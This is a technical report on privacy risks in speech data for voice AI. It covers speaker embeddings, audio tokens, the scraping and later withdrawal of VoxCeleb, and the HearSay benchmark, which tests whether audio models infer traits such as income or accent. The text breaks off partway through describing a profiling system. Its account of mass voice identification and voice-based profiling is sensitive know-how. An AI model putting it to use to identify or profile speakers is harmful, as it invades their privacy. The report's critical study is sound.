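# Privacy risks in collecting and training on speech data for voice-enabled AI models

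## What a voice recording contains and how it becomes training data

Voice-enabled AI models turn speech into text, turn text into speech, or hold a spoken conversation. Developers train them on speech corpora, which are collections of recordings, usually with transcripts. The largest now contain millions of hours of speech. Qwen (2026), the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, trained its speech synthesis model Qwen3-TTS on more than 5 million hours. Besides words, the recordings contain traces of the speakers' identity, age, health, mood and surroundings, whether or not anyone meant to collect them. Some of these traces remain in the data that developers compute from the recordings.

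Take a ten-second request to a phone assistant: "Remind me to pick up Dad's heart tablets from the pharmacy on Mill Road at six, and text Priya that I'll be late." The bare transcript already gives away a relative's illness, the speaker's whereabouts at six o'clock and the name of a contact. The sound adds a good deal more. Nautsch, Jasserand and colleagues (2019), in *The GDPR & Speech Data*, a joint paper by speech engineers and lawyers, divide the information in speech into linguistic (the words), paralinguistic (the manner, such as emotional tone) and extralinguistic (the speaker's body and background). A slightly finer division, with the room added, looks like this for the pharmacy request:

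| Layer | In the request | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Heart tablets, Mill Road, six o'clock, Priya | A relative's health, a location, a contact |
| Vocal tract | Pitch and resonance of the throat and mouth | Identity, sex, approximate age |
| Habits of speech | Accent, rhythm, choice of words | Region, first language, social background |
| Passing state | Slow pace, hoarseness, a strained tone | Tiredness, a cold, worry |
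| Surroundings | A television, a child, an echo, the microphone itself | Other people present, type of place, device |

The kinds of information in a voice recording overlap in the signal. King (2026) points out in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that pitch and duration carry both the speaker's identity and the linguistic content, which makes the two fundamentally hard to separate. A privacy filter therefore can't simply remove the speaker's identity and leave the linguistic content intact.

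Bäckström, Vali and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing*, tested how far different measurements narrow down a speaker's identity. Embeddings from a speaker recognition model disclosed the most, followed by the mix of speech sounds a person uses, linguistic style and pitch. All four disclosed something, so a company that deletes the audio but keeps the transcript still has a clue to the speaker's identity.

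### From sound to a speaker embedding

The phone's microphone produces a waveform, a list of air-pressure measurements. At 16,000 measurements a second, a common rate for speech, the ten-second request becomes 160,000 numbers. Patterns are hard to pick out in this list, so software usually converts it to a spectrogram. It cuts the sound into short overlapping slices and measures the energy of each slice in a series of frequency bands. With 80 bands and a new slice every hundredth of a second, the request becomes a grid of 80 by 1,000. Vowels show up as horizontal bands of energy, whose position depends on the vowel and on the size and shape of the speaker's throat and mouth.

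From the spectrogram a neural network can compute a speaker embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that recordings of one person lie close together. Developers get this behaviour by training the network to tell thousands of people apart, whatever those people happen to be saying. In the experiments of Liang, Li and Lee (2026), in *Text-Independent Speaker Verification Using Discrete Audio Tokens*, the list has 192 numbers. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which measures whether they point in the same direction:

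cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

To calculate the similarity, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the results, and divide by the product of the lists' lengths. Suppose the network gave only three numbers, with a = (2, 1, 2) for the pharmacy request, b = (2, 2, 1) for another request by the same person, and c = (1, −2, 2) for a stranger. Each list has length 3, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Then a · b = 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, and the similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. For the stranger, a · c = 2 − 2 + 4 = 4, which gives 4/9, or 0.44. Speaker verification compares a recording only with the person the speaker claims to be, while speaker identification compares it with everyone in a database.

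It is less clear how much an embedding holds besides identity. King thinks these networks rely on low-level cues from the vocal tract and generally miss accent and personal rhythm. But in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) guessed accent correctly for 64% of single utterances from the embedding alone, compared with 39% for weighted random guessing. The figure is rough because they used the nationality of celebrities as a stand-in for accent, but it suggests that an embedding computed only for recognition can carry more information than recognition requires.

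### The equal error rate

Someone has to pick a threshold to decide from a similarity score whether two clips share a speaker. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones. Suppose a tester scores ten pairs of clips that share a speaker and gets 0.95, 0.91, 0.89, 0.86, 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.66, 0.62 and 0.48. Ten pairs from different speakers score 0.65, 0.55, 0.50, 0.44, 0.40, 0.31, 0.27, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.05.

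| Threshold | False matches | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.70 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false match rate equals the false rejection rate, here 10%. Perfect separation gives 0% and guessing gives 50%. A voice login therefore needs a low EER, while hiding a speaker requires raising the attacker's EER as close to 50% as possible.

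The equal error rate (EER) has a weakness as a privacy measure because it describes average performance. *VoxGuard* (2025), a paper on measuring speech privacy, argues for examining attacks that make very few false matches, because a few reliable breaches can violate privacy even when the average looks safe. Bäckström and colleagues similarly object that the EER leaves out the worst case and the amount of information disclosed.

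At an equal error rate (EER) of 1%, comparing one clip with 100,000 strangers yields about 1,000 wrong matches, but it also cuts the attacker's list of candidates a hundredfold. Bäckström and colleagues measure disclosure in bits. Picking one person out of 100,000 takes 16.6 bits, and the voice supplies about 6.6 of them. Bits from independent clues add up, so a street name and a father's heart condition might supply much of the rest.

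### Audio tokens

Language models work on sequences of discrete symbols, and audio tokens represent sound in that form. *Discrete Audio Tokens* (Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method. An encoder turns each short slice of the waveform into a list of numbers, a quantiser replaces each list with the index of the nearest entry in a learned codebook, and a decoder rebuilds sound from the indexes.

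One codebook is too coarse for good sound, so many systems apply several in turn, each coding the error left by the one before. For example, to code 7.3, the software picks the closest value in a first codebook of {0, 5, 10}, which is 5, leaving an error of 2.3. It then picks 2 from a second codebook, {−2, 0, 2}, leaving 0.3, and 0.5 from a third, {−0.5, 0, 0.5}. These values add up to 7.5, close to the original, and the software stores only their three small indexes.

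Mimi, the tokeniser of the conversational model Moshi, for example, turns every 80 milliseconds of sound into eight codes, each from a codebook of 2,048 entries. Qwen's tokeniser produces 16 codes for the same stretch, so the pharmacy request becomes 2,000 codes. At 11 bits each, they take up under three kilobytes, roughly 1/175 of the size of the 24 kHz waveform.

How much information about the speaker remains after such compression depends on the type of token. Developers train acoustic tokenisers to rebuild the original sound, so their tokens capture speaker identity and background noise along with everything else, as *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) notes. Semantic tokens, which come from clustering the internal features of a speech model, hold mainly the linguistic content. However, Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025) warn in *On The Landscape of Spoken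 Language Models* that with too many clusters, the speaker's characteristics may remain in tokens meant to exclude them.

Liang and colleagues tested how much of a speaker's identity remains in acoustic tokens. A speaker recogniser trained directly on tokens from EnCodec, a widely used tokeniser, had an equal error rate (EER) of 3.38%, against 2.21% for one trained on spectral features of the original audio. When they decoded the tokens back into sound and trained an ordinary recogniser on that, the EER was 2.57%, which suggests that the tokens kept most of the identity information and the token recogniser had failed to use some of it. They then trained the token recogniser to imitate the spectral recogniser's embeddings, and on a larger corpus the gap shrank to 1.05% against 0.86%.

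Heavier compression removed some identity information, and the EER rose to 9.24% at 1.5 kilobits per second. This offers little protection, though, because tokenisers keep improving. Qwen reports a speaker-similarity score of 0.95 between original and rebuilt speech at about 2.2 kilobits per second, compared with 0.87 for Mimi at the same rate. The result also depends on the speaker recogniser. *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?* (2026) found that changing the recogniser reversed the apparent ranking of tokenisers. A failed attempt to recognise someone from tokens is therefore weak evidence that the tokens no longer identify them.

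A single code can also carry information about a speaker's traits. Ballier, Saloev and colleagues (2026), in *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?*, ran a corpus of 630 American speakers through Mimi and found that 265 of the 858 codes used in its second codebook occurred for only one sex. Some of these cases are probably due to chance, since a rare code may come from just a few people.

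### What each kind of model learns

A speech recognition model learns to map sound to text. Its developers want the same transcript whoever is speaking, so a person's manner of speaking is mostly a nuisance to them, but the model may still retain traces of it. Voice conversion systems often use a recogniser's output to represent the words. King notes that these systems are slightly more likely to leak information about the original speaker when they use the recogniser's probabilities over speech sounds instead of its final text.

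Speech synthesis, by contrast, needs the variation in how people speak. The same text can be said in many ways; in King's example, a speaker may stress any one of the three words in "I like apples". Older models averaged over the possibilities and produced flat, muffled speech that matched no human rendition. Current models learn the whole range of ways people speak and sample from it, so they have to learn accent and intonation, and they also pick up recording noise. Many can also clone a voice, producing new speech in a particular person's voice from a short sample. *Hello-Chat* (2026) describes an audio chat model that learned to do this from about 2.71 million hours of speech. Each training example paired the target speech with a different clip of the same speaker, so the model had to reproduce the voice instead of copying the clip. This training requires the developer to know which clips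 share a speaker, so the corpus has to group clips by speaker even if it contains no names.

According to King, most companies build these speech datasets with automated pipelines. Software crawls YouTube, podcast feeds and audiobooks, finds the speech, separates the speakers, discards poor recordings and transcribes the rest, all without asking the speakers.

Audio language models take sound as well as text and can answer questions about what they receive. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as an acoustic encoder, a projector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process, and the language model itself. A developer could avoid much of the privacy problem by chaining a speech recogniser, a text model and a speech synthesiser, so that the text model receives only words. Arora and colleagues call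 this chain a strong baseline, but say it adds delay, compounds errors and loses information the words don't contain, such as a sarcastic tone that may reverse a sentence's meaning. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) likewise warns that removing speaker and prosody information from tokens harms a model's handling of emotion. In the pharmacy example, the chain passes the request to the text model as one sentence, while an audio language model may also receive the worried tone and the sound of the television.

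### Where privacy can fail

Privacy can fail at four points: collection, retention, training and the model's output.

A device's microphone may record people who never addressed it. Nautsch and colleagues observe that the multiple microphones used to improve speech quality can also capture a distant bystander. Even the person who did address the device gave only limited consent. *Privacy-preserving Voice Analysis via Disentangled Representations* (2020) distinguishes consent to carrying out a command from consent to further analysis of mood or health, and mentions an Amazon patent on detecting emotion and mental health from users' voices.

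A company may keep a recording's waveform, transcript, embedding and acoustic tokens, perhaps in different systems with different deletion dates. A decoder can rebuild recognisable speech from acoustic tokens, so deleting the waveform but keeping the tokens leaves a usable copy of the voice.

During training, private details can pass from the recordings into the model, and *New Challenges for Content Privacy in Speech and Audio* (2023) warns that someone might later extract them. When other people use the model, it may repeat a detail from its training data, infer a trait of whoever is speaking, or produce speech in a real person's voice.

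People can replace a leaked password in a minute, and a good password contains no information about its owner. They can't easily change their voice, which comes from anatomy and long habit, and they expose it every time they speak in public. Services can limit some of the damage with cancelable biometrics, which means storing a transformed voice template that can be replaced after a breach, but the voice itself stays the same. Impostors also now need very little speech. Qwen3-TTS clones a voice from three seconds of audio, much less than the pharmacy request provides, and ZONOS3-Mini, which Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026) released with open weights, clones voices in real time on a laptop or smartphone.

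The law often distinguishes an ordinary recording from a voiceprint, a stored representation of a voice that can identify the speaker. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a recording of an identifiable person is personal data. Biometric data is a narrower category, which must result from "specific technical processing" and allow or confirm a person's unique identification. Under these definitions, the sound file and the 192 numbers computed from it can have different legal status. The strictest rules apply when the purpose is to identify someone. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) likewise applies its notice and written release requirements to voiceprints.

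On one view, a voice recording becomes an identifier only when someone processes it into one. But that processing now takes moments, and developers also compute embeddings for other purposes. Qwen3-TTS, for example, can use an embedding to clone a voice, which is imitation and arguably not identification. Nautsch and colleagues would draw the line earlier. They consider speech data in general likely to qualify as sensitive because speech reflects a person's biological and behavioural characteristics.

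## VoxCeleb and the identification of speakers from YouTube recordings

To learn to recognise speakers, a model needs many clips of many people, labelled by speaker. Researchers used to get such clips by paying volunteers to talk on the telephone. The main American collections, Switchboard and Mixer, recruited their speakers this way, and a company paid $27,500 to join the consortium that distributes them, according to *Benchmark Dataset Dynamics, Bias and Privacy Challenges in Voice Biometrics Research* (Rusti, Pnacek(ova) and colleagues, 2023). In 2017 Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman, of Oxford University's Visual Geometry Group, turned to YouTube instead. *VoxCeleb* (2017) described their software, which found celebrity interviews, extracted the speech and labelled each clip with the speaker's name. The group then released the recordings for free.

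### How software named the speakers

The software worked in five steps:

1. It started from a list of 2,622 well-known people, which the group had already used for VGG Face, a collection of photographs for training face recognition.
2. It searched YouTube for each name plus the word "interview" and downloaded the top 50 videos.
3. It detected the faces in every frame and linked them into tracks, so that each track followed one face through one shot.
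4. A network called SyncNet compared the mouth movements in each track with the sound. This removed dubbing, voice-overs and people who were on screen but only listening.
5. A face recognition network checked whether the speaking face belonged to the celebrity in the search. If it did, the clip got that person's name.

The VoxCeleb team identified speakers by face recognition, so nobody had to listen to the clips and label them. The team set strict thresholds to keep wrong names out, which also excluded many good clips. On benchmark data, the lip-matching step made almost no false detections but found only 61% of the speaking faces, and the face recognition step found 73%. The resulting dataset contains 153,516 utterances by 1,251 people.

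In *VoxCeleb2*, Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman (2018) repeated the collection process with a longer list of names, 100 videos per name and a detector that could follow faces in profile. They also used the voice model from the first round to find and delete duplicate clips. VoxCeleb2 has 2,442 hours of speech from 6,112 speakers, compared with 352 hours in the first set. The average is about 24 minutes per speaker, far more than the few seconds that current voice-cloning models need.

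Rusti and colleagues report that VoxCeleb's creators did not obtain the speakers' consent and at first justified the collection by calling the videos "open-source" media. The list of names came from a photograph dataset, and the people pictured in it apparently never gave consent either, according to *VGG Face*, a page on the website Exposing.ai.

Oxford later added a privacy notice that relies on Article 14(5)(b) of the UK GDPR, which excuses an organisation from informing people whose data it obtained elsewhere if doing so would take disproportionate effort. The provision mentions scientific research in particular. Even when this exemption applies, using biometric data to identify people still needs its own legal ground. Rusti and colleagues doubt that the exemption should cover speaker recognition, given the field's military roots and its use in surveillance. Celebrities are also easier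 to reach than most people whose voices end up in a web corpus.

### How a verification model learns from the clips

In the 2018 work, the software first trained a network to predict which of 5,994 speakers a clip came from, using a random three-second piece converted to a spectrogram. After each wrong prediction, it slightly corrected the network's weights. The resulting network could only choose among those 5,994 celebrities, which made it of little use for anyone else, so the team then replaced its last layer with one that outputs 512 numbers, the speaker embedding.

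The second stage trained the embedding on pairs of clips with a contrastive loss, a penalty that the training tries to reduce. In its usual form, with d for the distance between two embeddings and α for a chosen margin, the penalty is

d² for two clips of one speaker, and max(0, α − d)² for clips of two different speakers.

With a margin of 1, recordings of two different speakers incur a penalty of 0.36 at a distance of 0.4 and none at 1.2. Most such pairs soon become easy to separate, so the team concentrated on the hardest 1% of a random sample. They did not do the same for same-speaker pairs, because the pairs that sound least alike are often the ones where the face recogniser picked the wrong name.

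Many recent systems keep the sorting task and make it harder. *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (Li, Cheng and Li, 2025) starts from w2v-BERT 2.0, a model that had learned general patterns of speech from 4.5 million hours of unlabelled audio in 143 languages. It adapts the model using VoxCeleb2 and VoxBlink2, a later YouTube corpus. The loss function, ArcFace, lowers the correct speaker's score during training, so the penalty stays high until a clip is clearly closer to its own speaker than to any other.

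The standard test uses speakers who were not in the training data, so a low error rate shows that the network can tell new people apart by their voices. A tool trained on the voices of thousands of celebrities therefore also works on other people.

### From 7.8% to 0.12%

The standard VoxCeleb1 test asks whether pairs of clips share a speaker, and its speakers are the 40 celebrities whose names begin with E. The equal error rate (EER) on it has fallen about 65-fold since the first paper:

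| Year | System | Training speech | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Older statistical method (i-vectors) | VoxCeleb1 | 8.8% |
| 2017 | First VoxCeleb network | VoxCeleb1 | 7.8% |
| 2018 | Deeper network | VoxCeleb2 | 3.95% |
| 2020 | ECAPA-TDNN | VoxCeleb2 | 0.87% |
| 2025 | Adapted w2v-BERT 2.0 | VoxCeleb2 and VoxBlink2 | 0.12% |

The results above the last row are now out of date. Li and colleagues released their models. A version with 80% fewer parameters still reached an error rate of 0.18%, so a low error rate doesn't require a very large model.

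The test has become too small and too easy to show much more. *ReDimNet2+* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) used a copy with 37,611 pairs, on which an EER of 0.12% amounts to about 45 wrong decisions. Nagrani and colleagues picked the letter E for its balance of men and women, but Rusti and colleagues describe the 40 speakers as predominantly male and American. In 2020, 13% of the speaker recognition papers at Interspeech, a leading speech conference, tested their systems only on these 40 people. A harder list pairs different speakers only if they share a sex and nationality, and Li and colleagues' model had an EER of 0.55% on it.

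### From one comparison to a million

False matches increase with the size of the database. At a false-match rate of 1%, a search through a million strangers produces about 10,000 false matches.

A stricter threshold shortens the list but misses more matches. *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2025) reports how many an ordinary network misses on the harder VoxCeleb1 test list, and the last two rows below use its figures.

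| False-match rate | False matches among a million strangers | Chance of missing the right person |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, at an EER of 1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.12%, the best EER on the standard test | 1,200 | 0.12% |
| 0.1%, ordinary network, hard list | 1,000 | 13.4% |
| 0.01%, ordinary network, hard list | 100 | 27.9% |

The rates from the hard list slightly overstate the difficulty of identifying a speaker, because about half of a general population is of the other sex and easier to rule out. But few people in a real database will have recordings as good as a celebrity interview.

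Suppose the police have a recording of a threatening call and ten equally likely suspects, one of whom made it. At an EER of 1%, a match is 99 times as likely if the suspect is the caller as if he isn't, so it raises the probability that he made the call from 10% to about 92%. If the police instead search a million voices, each person who matches has only about a one in 10,000 chance of being the caller. The two procedures are easy to confuse, but if the police found their suspect through the search, comparing his voice with the recording again adds no evidence.

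The police could visit people on the list who were falsely matched. A mass search can still find the caller if the searcher has another clue, such as the caller's town. If one in 500 people in the database lives there, the list shrinks from 10,000 names to about 20.

Searchers can also rank everyone by similarity instead of applying a threshold. In 2017 the first VoxCeleb network ranked the correct speaker first out of 1,251 for 80.5% of clips. In Borodin and colleagues' tests on VoxCeleb1, the closest clip belonged to the right speaker 99.96% of the time, although some of that accuracy may come from matching clips of the same video, which share a room and microphone. On a collection drawn from VoxBlink2, 74% of the top results were right. A second step, which favours clips that resemble each other as well as the query, raised this to 77%. So each additional recording of a person in the database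 can make that person a little easier to find.

More speech from a person also makes them easier to identify. In *VoxTubeS*, Zhang, Lu and Yamagishi (2026) averaged the embeddings of 30 clips for each of 1,000 YouTube speakers and matched all of them correctly. Someone with a podcast or a video channel has published far more than 30 clips.

### Short, noisy and years-old recordings

Clips in VoxCeleb last about eight seconds on average, and the speakers mostly know they are on camera. In *OpenSVBench*, Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026) tested 18 publicly available systems on 9.15 million pairs of recordings from 16 sources, grouped into 11 kinds of difficulty. The best system, another adaptation of w2v-BERT 2.0, had an average EER of 9.96%, while a system of this type reaches 0.14% on the standard VoxCeleb test.

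The 18 systems were much more accurate on longer clips. Their mean EER on VoxCeleb fell from 31.2% with half-second clips to 4.7% with three-second clips. On CN-Celeb, a Chinese collection with more varied material, it fell only from 36.1% to 15.6%. Overlapping voices also increased errors, and in recordings from one meeting corpus the mean EER rose from 4.8% with light overlap to 17.6% with heavy overlap. The strongest systems did worst when the type of speech changed between the two recordings, for instance from an interview to singing, with EERs of 26% to 27%. Accents and dialects came next, at 20% to 22%.

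Gaps of years between recordings reduced accuracy less than one might expect. On two sets of parliamentary speeches, a system trained on VoxCeleb2 had an equal error rate (EER) of 3.6%, while a system of the same design trained on Chinese speech had 12.3%. The second system also did much worse on noise and echo, with an EER of 23.5% against 6.5%. The paper warns that its categories mix causes, since a set of old recordings may also differ in language and equipment, so these figures do not measure the effect of elapsed time alone.

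These poor results more or less protect the privacy of someone who says a half-second "stop" to a smart speaker, but for longer recordings the protection depends on how much effort the developer makes. Borodin and colleagues began with a public model whose equal error rate (EER) was 0.29% on complete VoxCeleb clips and 1.60% in their own test on four-second pieces. They trained it further on seven public corpora with 63,934 speakers, adding simulated noise, echo and telephone compression, and reduced the four-second figure to 0.35%. On a set of artificially degraded recordings, the EER fell from 7.21% to 1.99%. They acknowledge that error rates may be higher on real telephone lines.

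### Oxford withdrew the audio

VoxCeleb began as a free download of audio, video and metadata that included the speakers' names. Rusti and colleagues noted that, as of April 2023, Oxford had recently taken down the public link and put up the privacy notice. In *SynVox2*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2023) attributed the withdrawal of VoxCeleb2 to privacy problems and compared it to VGGFace2 and MS-Celeb-1M, two large face collections whose owners had also withdrawn them. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Oxford site still offered no audio or identifying metadata in July 2026.

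The withdrawal covered only one website. The *VoxCeleb* page at KAIST, a Korean university, still lists the YouTube address and timestamps of every clip, and offers the audio and video on request for research. Someone has uploaded both sets to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. About 272 gigabytes of the audio are also available as a torrent, which lets users download files directly from one another. According to the *voxceleb* page on Academic Torrents, the person who posted it did so because the creators had stopped giving access and other researchers needed to reproduce published results.

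That is a respectable reason, but it also means that speakers now have no single place to send an objection. If a speaker gets an interview removed from YouTube, it will disappear from collections that store only links, but the torrent will still contain their voice. Models trained on the recordings will also keep the voice in a different form. For example, Praat, a program used by phoneticians worldwide, includes a speaker model trained on VoxCeleb2, as Praat's *VoxCeleb CC-BY-4.0 license* explains.

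Copies of VoxCeleb are more sensitive than anonymous speech recordings because the speakers are named. *Who Do I Sound Like?* (2018) describes a harmless web demonstration that compared a visitor's voice with those of about 7,000 VoxCeleb speakers and pointed to YouTube videos of the closest matches. The same method can put a likely name on an unlabelled recording if the speaker is in the collection.

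### Collections grew from thousands of hours to millions

The two VoxCeleb datasets contain about 2,800 hours of speech in total, which was a large amount in 2018. Developers of speech recognition and synthesis systems can collect much more because they don't need speakers' names, only speech and usually text.

| Corpus | Hours | Source | Terms | Speaker information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb1 and 2 (2017–18) | 2,800 | YouTube interviews | CC BY 4.0 | Name, sex, nationality |
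| GigaSpeech (2021) | 10,000 with transcripts | Audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube | Non-commercial research and education | None |
| YODAS (2023) | Over 500,000 | YouTube videos with a Creative Commons licence | CC BY 3.0 | None, but the clips lead back to the videos |
| Emilia (2024) | 101,000, later 216,000 | Video sites, podcasts, part of YODAS | CC BY-NC 4.0, and CC BY 4.0 for the YODAS part | An automatic code per voice |

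Leaving out names protects speakers less than it seems to. Emilia's codes identify which clips within a source recording share a voice, which is what voice cloning requires. If a corpus keeps the video's address, the channel's title will often give the speaker's name.

Commercial developers disclose less. OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper, its speech recognition model, on 680,000 hours of audio and matching transcripts from the internet. It did not list the sites, so podcasters have no public list to check for their recordings. For the third large version, in 2023, it reported a million hours of that kind plus four million hours that an earlier Whisper had transcribed. When it introduced gpt-4o-transcribe in 2025, it did not state the number of hours and mentioned only specialised audio datasets. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, Dong, Lin and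 Lee (2026) observe that most developers of audio language models give no public access to their pretraining data. They had to build their study around two exceptions, Audio Flamingo 3 and Music Flamingo.

### Who can give permission

The case for using public recordings freely is strongest for VoxCeleb. The celebrities gave interviews to reach an audience, and the collection contains only words they had already said in public. Free data also lets universities check each other's results and work on problems that only companies with large private collections could otherwise study. The uploaders of the recordings in YODAS and in VoxTube, which Zhang and colleagues used, also invited reuse by choosing a Creative Commons licence.

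The uploader of an interview is often a broadcaster or a fan, and a copyright licence settles only copyright. Oxford VGG's *VoxCeleb Dataset*, the licence text for the collection, puts the data under CC BY 4.0, leaves copyright in the clips with the owners of the videos, and does not mention the rights of the people speaking. CC BY 4.0 itself excludes privacy and publicity rights, apart from a limited waiver of those that the licensor holds. A vlogger who publishes a video under this licence therefore waives some of her own rights but cannot waive those of a guest. Zhang and colleagues, whose source was fully licensed, still conclude that permission under the licence does not address biometric exposure.

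The GDPR's rules on biometric identification make an exception for data that the person has "manifestly made public". This exception may cover a speaker who uploads her own talk, but that is much harder to argue for a guest in someone else's video or a passer-by in the background. Even for the celebrities in VoxCeleb, it is open to dispute whether giving an interview makes their voiceprints public or only their opinions. People have already sued over scraped voices under Illinois law.

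The purpose of the collection seems to matter more than whether the video was public. A developer who transcribes a public lecture uses it more or less as the lecturer intended, to have the words understood. VoxCeleb's creators sorted recordings by name to teach machines to recognise people by voice, a use few interviewees could have expected when they were promoting a film.

Researchers could avoid the dispute over consent by recruiting volunteers, as Switchboard and Mixer did, but that is slow and expensive. Altering the voices has so far reduced accuracy too much. When Miao and colleagues trained a recogniser on several anonymised versions of VoxCeleb2, its equal error rate on the VoxCeleb1 test rose from 1.33% to 7.38% at best, about the same as that of the first VoxCeleb network in 2017.

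## What audio language models infer about a speaker's life and location

An audio language model can be asked to guess a speaker's age, income or location, whereas identifying the speaker requires a network trained for that task and a collection of known voices. Audio language models don't need specific training on incomes or accents because they learn such associations from large collections of sound and text. HearSay, a benchmark from January 2026, measures how well they guess from the voice alone.

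### How HearSay tested 13 models

For *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 22,064 clips and asked 13 models about eight traits of the speakers. Most clips come from videos of public lectures. A language model read the lecturers' official biographies and public records, and marked each trait as verified if the text stated it and inferred otherwise. The team discarded the inferred traits, and people checked the rest against the source text.

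Weight and health change over time, so the team took those labels from existing collections. The weights come from NISP, a corpus of 345 speakers, and the health labels come from VocalSound, a set of recorded coughs, sighs, laughter and throat clearing. Some of the ages come from VoxCeleb2.

The prompt told each model to act as a "Forensic Vocal Profiler" and to ignore what the speaker said. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether each answer matched the label. The team reported three measures:

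- Accuracy is the share of all clips for which the model gave the right answer. Refusals count as wrong, so a model that refuses half of the questions about sex and gets the rest right scores 50%, the same as a coin.
- The refusal rate is the share of questions the model declined on grounds of privacy or safety.
- The blind bias rate is how often the model picks a given answer when the audio is empty. If its answers are the same with and without a recording, it is guessing from habit.

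The table ranks the traits by how far the average open model beat chance. Wang and colleagues count nine of the 13 models as open.

| Trait | Options | Chance | Average of nine open models | Best of all 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 50% | 92.9% | 96.4% (MERaLION) |
| Accent | 7 | 14% | 25.9% | 54.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Age | 4 | 25% | 30.5% | 50.3% (MiniCPM-o-2.6) |
| Weight | 4 | 25% | 25.0% | 43.8% (Phi-4-Multimodal) |
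| Social class | 3 | 33% | 26.6% | 47.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Health | 2 | 50% | 42.9% | 49.6% (MERaLION) |
| Income | 3 | 33% | 25.9% | 61.2% (Qwen3-Omni-Flash) |
| Education | 4 | 25% | 14.5% | 58.3% (Qwen3-Omni-Flash) |

The four closed models averaged only 66% on questions about the speaker's sex, mainly because GPT-4o-Audio refused 63% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely refused these questions, and both scored about 94%.

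### Most of the scores are close to guessing

Wang and colleagues report that inference from audio beats random guessing by 46.4%. That figure matches the gap for sex alone, where the best model scored 96.4% and chance is 50%. On the other seven traits, the average open model scored 27.3%, slightly below the 29.4% expected from random guessing. Refusals explain only part of these low scores. For example, the open models refused just 5% of the questions about education and still scored well below chance on them.

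The team's chart compares chance with the best of the 13 models for each trait, and the best model varies by trait. Qwen3-Omni-Flash leads on income and education but scores 8% on social class and 21% on age. Someone could use these results to pick a different model for each trait, but would still be relying on scores from one set of speakers.

Some of the best scores also look doubtful. MERaLION has the second-highest score on income, 51.7%, but the blind bias test showed that its answers hardly depended on the recording. If it gave nearly everyone the same answer, about half of the speakers must have belonged to that income group. The proper baseline would then be about 50%, making Qwen3-Omni-Flash's 61.2% much less impressive. Wang and colleagues describe the categories as well balanced, which is hard to reconcile with MERaLION's result.

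The choice of speakers also matters, because people who give public lectures are practised speakers and many are highly educated. In the published examples, models linked high income to precise diction and low social class to a noticeable accent. These stereotypes may match the labels for this group but fail for other speakers. The marking was also loose in places. For example, the published successes include the same answer, 50 to 60 years old, for a speaker labelled "senior adult" and another labelled "the elderly".

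Models given only a transcript scored below chance, so the lecturers' words did not reveal the answers. No model reached 50% on health, even with the audio. Coughs and sighs are a poor test of health, and the clinical evidence on illness and speech is a better guide.

*The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a partial check on these results because it earlier tested one of the same models, Qwen2-Audio, on other recordings. The model guessed sex correctly for 98% of clips, compared with 95% in HearSay. On age it scored 68%, where random guessing would give 17%, but in HearSay it scored 23%, where random guessing would give 25%. The result for sex is therefore solid, but the result for age depends heavily on the recordings and how the answers were marked.

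### Reasoning and defensive prompts

HearSay also tests step-by-step prompts, which ask a model to describe the voice, connect the description to the trait and then answer. With these prompts, Qwen3-Omni-Flash gained 7.0% on education, 10.8% on income and 22.1% on accent. Other models got worse, with Kimi-Audio losing 13.7% on income and Qwen2.5-Omni losing 23.5% on weight.

If these changes are in percentage points, they do not fit the main results. Kimi-Audio scored only 2% on income there, so its score could not have fallen by 13.7 points. The paper also calls the accent gain a 4.5-fold improvement, which implies a rise from about 6% to 28%. Qwen3-Omni-Flash already scored 28% on accent in the main results. Those results may already include step-by-step reasoning for this model, so adding the gains to the figures in the table would be a mistake.

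The team then tested a simple defence, a prompt telling the model to respect privacy and avoid speculative inferences. Across six models, the average refusal rate rose from 28% to almost 100% for income, from 5% to 58% for education and from 1% to 32% for age. It reached only 14% for accent and stayed at 0.9% for sex. The prompt therefore mostly suppressed answers that were often wrong, while the models still identified the speaker's sex, nearly always correctly.

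### Profiles from everyday sound

HearSay excludes the words and most of the background sound, which a real eavesdropper would also use. *The Man Behind the Sound* built profiles of 120 people, each with several clips and 12 traits: age, sex, accent, health, habits, personality, social preferences, social class, income, occupation, education and marital status.

Experts invented 80 of the people by searching public recordings for sounds that suggested a trait, combining the traits at random, and using voice conversion to make the voice consistent across each person's clips. The other 40 are characters from six American television dramas that premiered after September 2024, too recent for most of the models to have learned the plots.

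The team paired an audio model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a text model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a system called Gifts:

1. The text model reads a transcript and a description of the sounds, and suggests what the audio model should listen for.
2. The audio model guesses the trait.
3. The text model writes short questions about clues that would support the guess, and the audio model answers each with "true", "false" or "uncertain".
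4. The text model decides whether the guess is reasonable. If it isn't, the audio model guesses once more and the text model chooses between the two.
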